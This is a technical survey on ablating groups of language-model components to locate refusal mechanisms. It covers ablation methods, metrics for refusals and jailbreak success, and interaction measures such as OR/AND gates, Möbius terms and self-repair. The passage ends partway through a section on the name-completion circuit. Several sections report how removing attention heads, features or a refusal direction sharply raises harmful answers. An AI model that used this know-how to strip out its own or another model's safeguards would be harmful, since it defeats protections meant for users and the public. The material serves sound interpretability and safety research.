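# Interaction effects and redundancy when groups of model components are ablated to study safety

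## What is ablated, and what counts as breaking safety?

Chat assistants built on language models usually refuse requests for dangerous help. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its outputs. To find the parts of a model responsible for refusals, they switch parts off and record whether the model still refuses. They call this *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. A *component* is any part researchers can switch off separately, from a single weight to a whole layer.

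The simplest experiment removes one component at a time. But researchers usually explain a behaviour by identifying a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce it, and removing single components can suggest a circuit but not confirm it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends confirming a circuit by replacing many components at once and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

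Removing components in groups also helps test how fragile a model's safeguards are. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled a single attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. For each harmful request, they chose the head that their score ranked highest. The share of harmful answers rose from 4 to 64 per cent. A model that withstands the loss of any single component may still fail when it loses a particular pair or trio, and only joint removals can reveal that.

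Knowing which parameters matter for safety is also useful in practice, because developers could freeze them during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to new work. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data look harmless. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) examined four methods for finding these parameters and found that the parameters identified varied with the set of prompts used.

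The reliability of these experiments therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the effects of removing single components predict the effect of removing a group. If they did, a model with 1,024 attention heads would need only 1,024 tests, whereas testing every pair would take 523,776. Often they do not, because other components partly compensate for the removal (*self-repair*) or because the removed components depended on each other. The second is whether the sets that researchers find are stable across collections of harmful prompts. Freezing a set found with one collection achieves little if another collection yields different parameters.

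### The running sum inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running sum that the model carries through all its layers. In each layer, attention heads read the stream at the current and earlier tokens and add their results to it. An MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's position separately) then reads the new sum and adds its own result. Leaving normalisation aside, the final state at a token is

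final state = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

The model converts this state into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A refusal typically begins when the opening words of a phrase like "I'm sorry" get high scores.

Each term in the formula depends on the sum its component receives as input. Removing an early head therefore subtracts that head's term and also changes the input to every later head and MLP layer, which changes what they add. Removed components interact because of this dependence.

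Researchers can cut the model up coarsely or finely. In the models that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied, heads and MLP layers together number between 234 and 1,188, while the neurons inside the MLP layers number between 229,376 and 350,208. A *neuron* in this sense is one of the intermediate values that an MLP layer computes before it adds to the stream. (Usage varies: in one of the methods that Li and colleagues examined, a neuron is a row or column of a weight matrix.)

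Results can depend on whether researchers ablate attention heads and MLP layers or individual neurons. Li and Subramani studied six ordinary tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions. The sets of heads and MLP layers they identified for each task varied little between examples, but ablating one task's set hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own set. Sets of neurons were specific to their task but varied widely between examples. Both results are a reason to check whether any "safety component" serves safety in particular, although neither concerns refusal.

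A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers ablate learned features instead. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, the numbers passing through it, from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each feature is one of these directions, and many have a readable meaning, such as an apologetic tone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 50 of 32,768 features to describe each activation of 2,048 numbers. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) follows a typical procedure, which is to encode an activation into features, set the chosen ones to zero, and put the rebuilt activation back into the model.

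### Three ways to switch a component off

*Zero ablation* sets a component's output to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the component's output on another randomly drawn input.

Zero, mean and resampling ablation remove different things. A head's output consists of an average plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation deletes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation deletes only the varying part. Resampling also preserves whatever is constant across the reference inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage because it lets researchers isolate a narrow skill from general grammar. In safety work, however, it can hide a head's effect. If a head writes the same signal on every harmful prompt and the reference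 set contains only harmful prompts, mean ablation restores that signal, so the head appears to do nothing.

All three can also put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Later layers learned to work with the component present, so zero has no special meaning to them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early report of self-repair, prefers resampling because every substituted value is one that the component really produces. But a natural value can still be a poor fit for the values around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*), both on the disc's edge, gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also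 measured shifts of this kind in real networks, including in activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder. Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved. Others activate pathways that normal inputs leave dormant, causing behaviour that the intact model would not show.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, and *spoofing*, the insertion of false or contradictory information. To estimate the split, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage; any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an old model, which had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the minimum damage was 11 per cent of the damage under zero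 ablation, 18 per cent under resampling and 33 per cent under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods therefore came from the replacement value. It is not known whether these proportions hold for refusal in larger models, but ablating a group replaces many values at once, and each can add its own false information.

The ablation method can change a safety result. Zhou and colleagues compared a method that blurs what an attention head picks out of the prompt with one that shrinks the head's output. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads had little overlap. When groups of one to five heads were ablated in Llama-2-7b-chat, the blurring method raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 0.68 on one collection of harmful requests and 0.63 on another. The corresponding average increases with the shrinking method were 0.02 and 0.00.

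Every method also needs a control, because removing any sizeable set of components weakens a model, whether or not those components are relevant. Li and Subramani therefore compare each chosen set with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. Only damage beyond what the random set causes counts as evidence that the chosen set matters.

### Refusing, complying and talking nonsense

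Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues formulate this training as minimising −log *p*(refusal | harmful request), which makes refusal text more probable when the request is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a single *refusal direction* in the residual stream of each of 13 open chat models. Erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused the models to refuse harmless ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the same kind of erasure worked less reliably in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

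The experiments mostly use two measures. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines, and many papers compute it by searching replies for stock phrases such as "As an AI". The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge, usually another language model. Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal score and a separate safety score because a phrase search cannot show whether a reply is coherent or harmful.

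This separation is essential in ablation studies because ablation can damage the model's language as well as its refusals. A model that emits random strings has a refusal rate of zero but gives no useful answers. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem when they removed larger groups of heads. On one collection of requests, the attack success rate rose by 0.63 with one head removed, by 0.72 with three and by only 0.66 with five. Larger removals sometimes produced nonsense, which they scored as failed attacks. A search for refusal phrases would have counted the same nonsense as successful attacks, reversing the apparent interaction between the heads even though the model's behavior was identical.

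Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, put a number on the error. They collected human ratings of 1,361 replies to harmful requests, most of them disguised by one of 17 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a negative correlation with the human one (−0.39, where 1 would be the same order and −1 the exact reverse). Their own scoring rule is

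score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Refusals score zero, and so does gibberish.

Evasive replies are harder to detect than gibberish because they are fluent. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ablated a group of sparse-autoencoder features tied to refusing questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. Refusal phrasing fell from 100 to 35 per cent of replies, but a judge model's labels showed mostly a change of manner, with formal refusals falling from 65 to 40 per cent and deflections rising from 35 to 50 per cent. Compliance rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, too little to distinguish from chance in a small sample.

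Newer evaluations therefore score several properties. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal, partly because a reply can appear cooperative but be too vague to use. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against the removal of refusal, uses a judge to decide whether each reply refuses, is coherent and directly attempts the request, and a separate classifier to assess harm. These four properties seem the right minimum for ablation studies to measure.

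Judges also make mistakes, both overcounting and undercounting successful attacks. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six common evaluators on replies that people had already labelled. On a set without outright refusals, only 65 per cent of the replies that JailbreakBench called successful attacks were correctly classified. Such false positives inflate the attack success rate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) documents the opposite error in small judge models, which classified compliant answers as evasive and under-reported success more than twentyfold. Attack success rates are therefore not comparable between papers that use different judges, and a difference of a few points between two ablations may be due to judge error.

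### Sets that break a behaviour

A *minimal breaking set* is a set of components whose joint removal breaks a behaviour, while removing only some of them does not. Suppose refusal needs component A and at least one of B and C. Removing A breaks refusal, and so does removing both B and C, so {A} and {B, C} are minimal breaking sets. Removing only B or only C does nothing, because each is a *backup component* for the other, meaning that its removal matters more once the other is gone. Removing {A, B} also breaks refusal, but this set is not minimal because removing A alone is enough.

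A minimal breaking set need not be the smallest one. In this example {A} is the smallest, but {B, C} is also minimal, and a search that stopped at {A} would miss the redundancy between B and C. A breaking set also differs from a circuit that suffices to produce the behaviour. The example has two small sufficient circuits, {A, B} and {A, C}, and refusal survives if a researcher ablates everything except one of them. A breaking set must therefore damage every sufficient circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a duality of this kind between sufficient circuits and small "blocking" sets, and use it to find smaller circuits in image-recognition networks.

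The simplest way to check that a breaking set is minimal is to put the removed components back one at a time and confirm that refusal returns in each case, but this can miss a smaller breaking set. Hadad and colleagues call the corresponding property of circuits local minimality, and they show its weakness with a toy circuit of three parts. Two of the parts cancel each other, so removing either one ruins the output, while removing both leaves it correct. The one-at-a-time check is enough if removing more components can never restore refusal. Otherwise, researchers must test every smaller combination, and a set of ten has 1,022 of them. A claim of minimality also holds only for the kind of ablation, prompts, judge and threshold for "broken" used in the test.

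Published papers use "minimal" loosely. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced a circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a circuit is minimal if every member matters once some other members are removed. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) calls a set of components minimal if steering through it alone (adding a refusal signal there) has nearly the same effect as steering through all the components considered. Those sets held 28 to 48 per cent of the components. This result is about sufficiency and leaves open whether removing the same sets would stop a model from refusing.

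Researchers compare sets from different searches using *intersection over union*, the number of components that all the sets share divided by the number that appear in any of them. For two sets, it is also called the Jaccard index. Two sets of ten components with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33, and identical sets score 1. Li and colleagues apply the measure to ten sets at once, which is a stricter test because each further set can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. The score also depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each hold 1 per cent of a model's parameters score about 0.005, whereas two random halves of the model score about 0.33.

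## How is an interaction between removed components measured?

To measure the interaction between two components, A and B, researchers run the model four times: intact, without A, without B, and without both. Each run gives a score for the behaviour, such as the refusal rate or the gap between the logits of two possible answers. The *damage* D from an ablation is the intact model's score minus the score after the ablation. The interaction is the joint damage minus the two single damages:

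I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B).

A positive interaction is super-additive damage: removing both components hurts more than the sum of the single removals. A negative interaction is sub-additive damage. The same formula can also be written as

I(A, B) = [D(A, B) − D(A)] − D(B).

The bracketed term is the damage from removing B when A is already gone, so the interaction measures how much removing A changes B's importance. A backup component therefore produces a positive interaction, but other arrangements can too.

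Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an example from GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Its score is the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the invalid ones. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374, ablating another lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216. These figures come from mean ablation. Resample ablation gave an interaction of +0.194, so in this case the finding does not depend on the replacement value.

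The components can also be of different kinds, or whole groups. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies the formula to an attention head and an MLP layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reports interactions too large to ignore. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven heads together from GPT-2 small caused damage of 1.30, while the damages from removing each head alone sum to 0.67.

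### OR, AND and ADDER gates

Three simple cases show what the sign of an interaction can mean. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* as logic gates, in which two or more components feed a receiver. In an OR gate, either component is enough to activate the receiver. In an AND gate, activating the receiver takes both. In an ADDER gate, each component contributes a share of the activation. If full activation counts as 1 and the two ADDER shares are equal, the damages are as follows.

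| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An OR gate for refusal might consist of two heads that each detect a dangerous request. The model still refuses after either head alone is ablated, so single ablations would make both look irrelevant. An AND gate might consist of an early head that marks a dangerous word and a later head that turns the mark into a refusal. Ablating either one stops the refusal, and ablating the other as well has no further effect. The damage from ablating components that work in series therefore tends to be sub-additive.

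Chen and colleagues also built the gates in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. In the OR and AND gates, each head always outputs 1, and only the function applied to their sum *x* differs. Both functions use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function ReLU(*x* − 1) gives 1 when both heads are active and 0 otherwise, which is an AND gate. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) gives 1 unless both heads are removed, which is an OR gate. Neither head changes its output when the other is removed, so a nonlinear function of their sum is enough to create an interaction, and super-additive damage alone does not prove self-repair.

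### How a threshold can imitate a backup

A refusal threshold can produce an interaction even when the components' effects on the model's scores add. Suppose a model refuses whenever its margin, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, is above 0. On one request the margin is 3, and two heads contribute 2 each. Removing one head leaves a margin of 1, so the model still refuses. Removing both leaves −1, so it complies. Measured in refusals lost, the damage is 0 for removing either head alone and 1 for removing both, so the interaction is +1, as in an OR gate. Measured by the margin, the damage is 2 for either head and 4 for both, so the interaction is 0. No part of the model, including the other head, compensates for a removed head.

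The same two heads can also look like an AND gate. On a request where the margin starts at 1, removing either head is enough to end the refusal, so the damage is 1 for each head alone and 1 for both together, and the interaction is −1. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of request would give average damages of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and an interaction of 0. Averaging the refusal rate over many prompts can therefore hide interactions as well as create them.

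Measuring the probability of refusal instead of a yes-or-no verdict reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the probability follows the standard logistic curve, margins of 3, 1 and −1 correspond to probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. The damage is then 0.22 from removing either component alone and 0.68 from removing both, so the interaction is +0.24.

Rates also cannot exceed 1. If removing one head raises the attack success rate by 0.63, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, removing a second head with the same effect on its own cannot add another 0.63. The combined damage would look sub-additive however the two heads were connected.

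The remedy is to compute the interaction on both the margin and the refusal rate. If it is close to zero on the margin but clearly positive on the rate, a threshold explains the result without a backup. Under either explanation, the super-additive damage matters for the safeguard's robustness, because the model stops refusing only when both heads are removed.

### Groups of three or more

Pairwise interactions do not always account for the damage from a larger group. The general method, Möbius inversion, gives every set of components its own interaction term: the part of its damage that smaller sets leave unexplained. For a set T, the term is

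m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R), summed over every subset R of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T and the damage from removing nothing is 0. The signs alternate with the size of the subset. For a single component the term is its damage, for a pair it is the interaction defined above, and for three components it is

m(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C).

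The terms of all the subsets of a group add up exactly to the group's damage. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) states both directions of this conversion for any function defined on sets, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the version for ablations.

In the earlier example, a refusal needs component A and at least one of B and C. The single terms are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and removing any two components, or all three, does damage of 1. Among the pairs, only {B, C} has a non-zero term, +1. The term for all three is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The terms sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is the damage from removing everything. Removing A alone or B and C together breaks the refusal, so the −1 corrects for counting the same damage twice.

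If damage counts as 1 when the behaviour breaks and 0 when it survives, the interaction term for a minimal breaking set of two or more components is always +1, because removing any smaller subset does no damage. For example, if any one of three components can sustain the behaviour alone, their pairwise interactions are zero and their three-way term is +1, so a researcher who tested only pairs would find no interaction.

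The sign of a three-way term is harder to interpret than the sign of a pairwise one. Three components in series, where any single removal breaks the behaviour, give a three-way term of 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. Three components that back each other up also give +1, so the single and pairwise terms are needed to tell the two cases apart.

The number of subsets doubles with each added component. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, 26 heads have about 67 million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43. In practice, researchers measure only pairwise interactions, restrict the analysis to a few components, or treat a whole group as one component.

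### Noising and denoising

The experiments so far start from a model that shows the behaviour and remove something. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising* and distinguish it from the reverse, *denoising*. Both need a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. For refusal, these could be a harmful request and a similar harmless one. Noising tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts the component's output from the clean prompt, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

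Noising one component at a time finds both members of an AND gate but neither member of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both procedures find the members of an ADDER gate. Noising starts with every component on, and switching one off shuts an AND gate but leaves an OR gate open. Denoising starts with every component off, and switching one on opens an OR gate but not an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) attributes the difference to these starting states, and Chen and colleagues prove it for simple gates that connect directly to the output.

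Chen and colleagues then examine what a search for the smallest circuit will keep. Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's output when everything else is ablated, and *complete* if ablating it destroys the behaviour. One edge of an OR gate is enough to activate the receiver, so a second edge makes the circuit larger but no more faithful. The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit instead contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate.

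If researchers look for "the refusal circuit" by searching for the smallest circuit that still refuses, the search leaves out backup components by design, and ablating the circuit it returns may not stop the model from refusing.

Which edge of an OR gate survives is largely arbitrary. A greedy search tests edges in sequence and permanently removes those that seem unnecessary. It removes the first OR edge because doing so has no effect, then keeps the second because it has become essential. Testing the second edge first would reverse the choice. In methods that learn which edges to keep, the starting values determine which edge survives. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients miss both edges because they leave all the others in place. Chen and colleagues repeated searches with 30 random seeds on the name-completion task. When a learned method selected 5,000 edges, two circuits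 found by noising differed on average by about 510 more edges than two circuits found by noising and denoising together.

They propose running both procedures and comparing the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed either one or two edges leading into the same receiver. For AND edges, removing one changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates joined components with different functions.

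However, the labels depend on the search method. If the noising search returns many more edges than the denoising search, ADDER edges are labeled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits equal in size. The greedy method found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge, while the learned selection found far more ADDER edges. A claim such as "a third of this circuit is redundant" would therefore describe the search method at least as much as the model.

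### The interaction inside a single ablation

Even the removal of one component involves an interaction, because the component works alongside everything else in the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separate the two by combining noising and denoising. Write Y(rest, component) for the model's score, where the first entry names the prompt that the rest of the model reads and the second names the prompt that supplies the component's output. Then

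noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted),

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted),

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

They call the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect*, because it measures what the component contributes while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. The interaction is how much that contribution changes when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The usual ablation experiment measures only the sum of the pure indirect effect and the interaction.

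The pure effect and the interaction can nearly cancel. In the name-completion task, the sentence mentions two people, one of them twice, and the right answer is the person mentioned once. One head that copies the correct name has a pure effect of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads. Its interaction is −2.281, so its effect under noising is only 0.294, the twelfth highest. Another head, which helps to detect the repeated name, has a pure effect of only 0.020 but an interaction of 1.062. Its effect under denoising is small because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring this head alone gives later heads little to use.

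This interaction has the opposite sign to the one used for pairs. If a component and the rest of the model form an OR gate, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so the interaction is −1, whereas the table of damages gives an OR gate +1. The signs differ because this formula measures what a component's presence adds, while the one for pairs measures the damage from removing it. Readers need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret the sign.

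Two things determine the size of the interaction: the distance between the inputs and the curvature of the computation that follows. Let *m* be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *b* the change in everything that bypasses it, and *f* the function that turns their sum into a score. The interaction is

f(m + b) − f(m) − f(b) + f(0).

If *f* is a straight line, this is zero however large *m* and *b* are. If *f*(*z*) = *kz*², it is 2*kmb*, which grows with both changes and with *k*, the strength of the curve. Real activations are long lists of numbers, but the general result has the same form:

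|interaction| ≤ ‖m‖ × ‖b‖ × (greatest curvature of f in the region between the four states),

where ‖m‖ is the length of the change and curvature is the size of the second derivatives.

The experiments fit this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved a head's output from its clean value to its corrupted value. For six heads with different roles, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differ by one word, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.996. On the name-completion task with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

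For refusal, the bound suggests that a harmful and a harmless request that differ by one word will tend to show smaller interactions than two unrelated requests. Interactions are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different kinds of prompt pair. Measured interactions also depend on the test model. Some benchmarks for circuit searches use transformers that the program Tracr compiles from short pieces of code, and these keep each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a search can handle interacting components.

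### Why removing every head can cost less than removing the circuit

Interactions can be measured between groups of components by treating each group as a single component. The published name-completion circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated these 26 heads on 1,000 prompts, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68.

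The pairwise formula accounts for the difference. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the gap by 1.44, and the interaction between the two groups was −2.52. Therefore

D(all heads) = 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67,

which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. In the intact model the outside heads help, since removing them costs 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, removing them changes the damage by 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08, which is a recovery. Without the circuit, the outside heads push the model towards the wrong name. The ordering was not a product of averaging, since it held on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

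A behaviour can thus partly return when researchers remove more of the model. In that case, the simple check for a minimal breaking set, which puts components back one at a time, can fail. Researchers running similar tests on refusal would need to consider that a larger ablation might restore refusals that a smaller one had suppressed.

The result also shows that components can have a negative interaction without being in series. The heads outside the circuit are not in series with it, but whether they help or harm depends on whether the circuit is present. Some pairs within the circuit do fit the AND pattern of components in series. All 36 pairings of a head that tracks the repeated name with a later head that uses this information had negative interactions, the lowest being −0.503.

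Positive interactions are equally ambiguous. Two heads in the circuit work against the correct answer. Removing one of them from the intact model improves the score by 1.25, a damage of −1.25. If a certain earlier head has already been removed, the improvement is only 0.62. The interaction is therefore −0.62 − (−1.25) = +0.63, but the harmful head and the earlier head are not backups for each other. The harmful head just does less harm when the earlier one is gone. Several heads that the literature lists as backups also have almost no interaction with the heads they supposedly replace. An interaction shows that two components affect each other's importance, but further experiments are needed to explain how.

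### Redundancy, synergy and the trouble with the words

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single signed number with three, because one number can have several causes. It measures a component's *gain*, the improvement from switching it on, for every combination of other components that might already be on. The smallest gain is the component's *unique* part. Its gain when no other component is on, minus the smallest gain, is the *redundant* part. Its largest gain, minus its gain when no other component is on, is the *synergistic* part. The three parts add up to the largest gain.

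The definitions give a different result for each gate. In an OR gate, A adds 1 alone and 0 when B is already on, so its unique, redundant and synergistic parts are 0, 1 and 0. In an AND gate, A adds 0 alone and 1 with B, so the parts are 0, 0 and 1. In an ADDER gate, A always adds 0.5, so the parts are 0.5, 0 and 0. Redundancy in this sense goes with super-additive damage, and synergy with sub-additive damage.

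Their main theoretical example has three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs reveals nothing about the output, which can be predicted only from all three together. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect across the pairs, giving values of +1/4 or −1/4, as if the pairs interacted. Their own method gives each input a synergistic part of 1/2 and nothing else. The example is a good argument against stopping at pairs, but not against Möbius inversion, whose three-way term captures the effect.

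Aghilar and colleagues also tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the name-completion circuit. For each pair, they recorded the strongest synergy and redundancy found in any context. A head that recognises repeated patterns and the heads that use its output had an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003, which agrees with the serial dependence in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results. The same head and one that detects duplicate names had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy.

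Other results are less clear. The summary describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but in the ten-head analysis the heads that copy names have an average synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of only 0.165. The balance also depends on how many heads the analysis includes. For one group of four heads, synergy and redundancy were 0.200 and 0.039 in the ten-head analysis, but 0.148 and 0.158 in the 26-head analysis. Pairs of a harmful head and an earlier head are measured as strongly redundant, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments show that the harm depends on the earlier head. Reporting three numbers instead of one preserves more information, but it is still not enough to identify a mechanism.

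Other authors reverse the meanings of "synergistic" and "redundant". *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), divides the damage from ablating two heads together by the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. It labels ratios above 1 "synergistic" and ratios below 1 "redundant". By that rule, the two members of an OR gate would be synergistic, even though each can replace the other. The paper describes heads with ratios between 0.16 and 0.28 as substitutable backups, but mutual backups should produce ratios above 1.

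Cancellation is a more likely explanation for at least one of those pairs. The study measures damage as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which ignores the direction of the change. Removing both heads changed the predictions by 0.004, while removing one of them alone changed them by 0.011, so the second removal seems to have undone part of the first one's effect. A ratio is also undefined for a perfect OR gate, where the interaction matters most, because removing either component alone does no damage.

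Other papers define "synergy" without reference to removal. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) calculates it from the statistics of heads' activations while the model runs normally. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies Möbius inversion to a measure of how varied the heads' attention patterns are, so the value it computes for a pair of heads is the information they share. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) uses "synergy function" for the entire set of Möbius terms, whatever their sign. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a claim that two safety heads are "synergistic".

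### When single effects are enough

Measuring interactions takes a lot of compute, and the effects of ablating components one at a time sometimes predict the damage from ablating a group well enough. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes a way to test this. The researcher fits an additive model, which predicts the effect of changing a group by adding up one number per component, and checks its predictions on combinations not used in the fit. If the errors are systematic, the researcher tries a simple correction, such as multiplying every prediction by the same factor, and adds terms for pairs only if that fails.

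In one of Erramilli's tests, a single scaling factor raised the share of variation explained by a gradient-based estimate from 0.818 to 0.960. For name completion in GPT-2 small, however, the additive model was not enough. Of three interactions between groups of heads, the one between the heads that copy the correct name and those that work against it improved the predictions most.

The result was different for refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an additive model with a simple correction explained 98.3 per cent of the variation in a refusal score on new combinations. Adding pairwise interaction terms did not detectably improve the predictions. This is evidence that refusal need not involve strong interactions, though it covers only one model and one family of interventions. Erramilli also shows that the possible error of an additive model grows with the size of the intervention, so a result for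 moderate changes may not hold for complete removal.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about individual neurons. It applies the pairwise formula to 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. The sum of the interactions correlates only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with the shortfall that the single-neuron effects leave on each prompt, so it does not provide a consistent correction. But the pairs came from the 20 or 30 neurons with the highest individual importance. A neuron that matters only when another is missing would have a low individual score, so it would not have been tested.

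Removing components can damage refusal super-additively even when the refusal score is additive. If the model refuses whenever the score is above a threshold, and the two heads each contribute 2 to a margin of 3 above it, they would pass Erramilli's test without any pair terms. But the model would stop refusing only when both heads were removed.

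## What shows that models make up for a lost component?

To demonstrate self-repair, researchers measure the other components' contributions before and after an ablation and check whether they shift towards restoring the answer. A positive interaction between two components does not prove that removing one changes what the other does, because a threshold can produce the same interaction.

They can do this because the final state of the residual stream is a sum. With the final normalisation held fixed, each component adds a definite amount to the gap between the logits of two possible answers. This amount is the component's *direct contribution*. If no other component responded, ablating a component would cost exactly its direct contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) therefore uses a measure equivalent to

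self-repair = direct contribution removed − damage.

If a head contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the gap by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. If the gap falls by more than the head contributed, later components have started to perform worse, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

### The name-completion circuit

The best-documented case is the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, called *indirect object identification*. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time.

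The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Finally, *name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name (they read mainly from its position) and copy it to the output.

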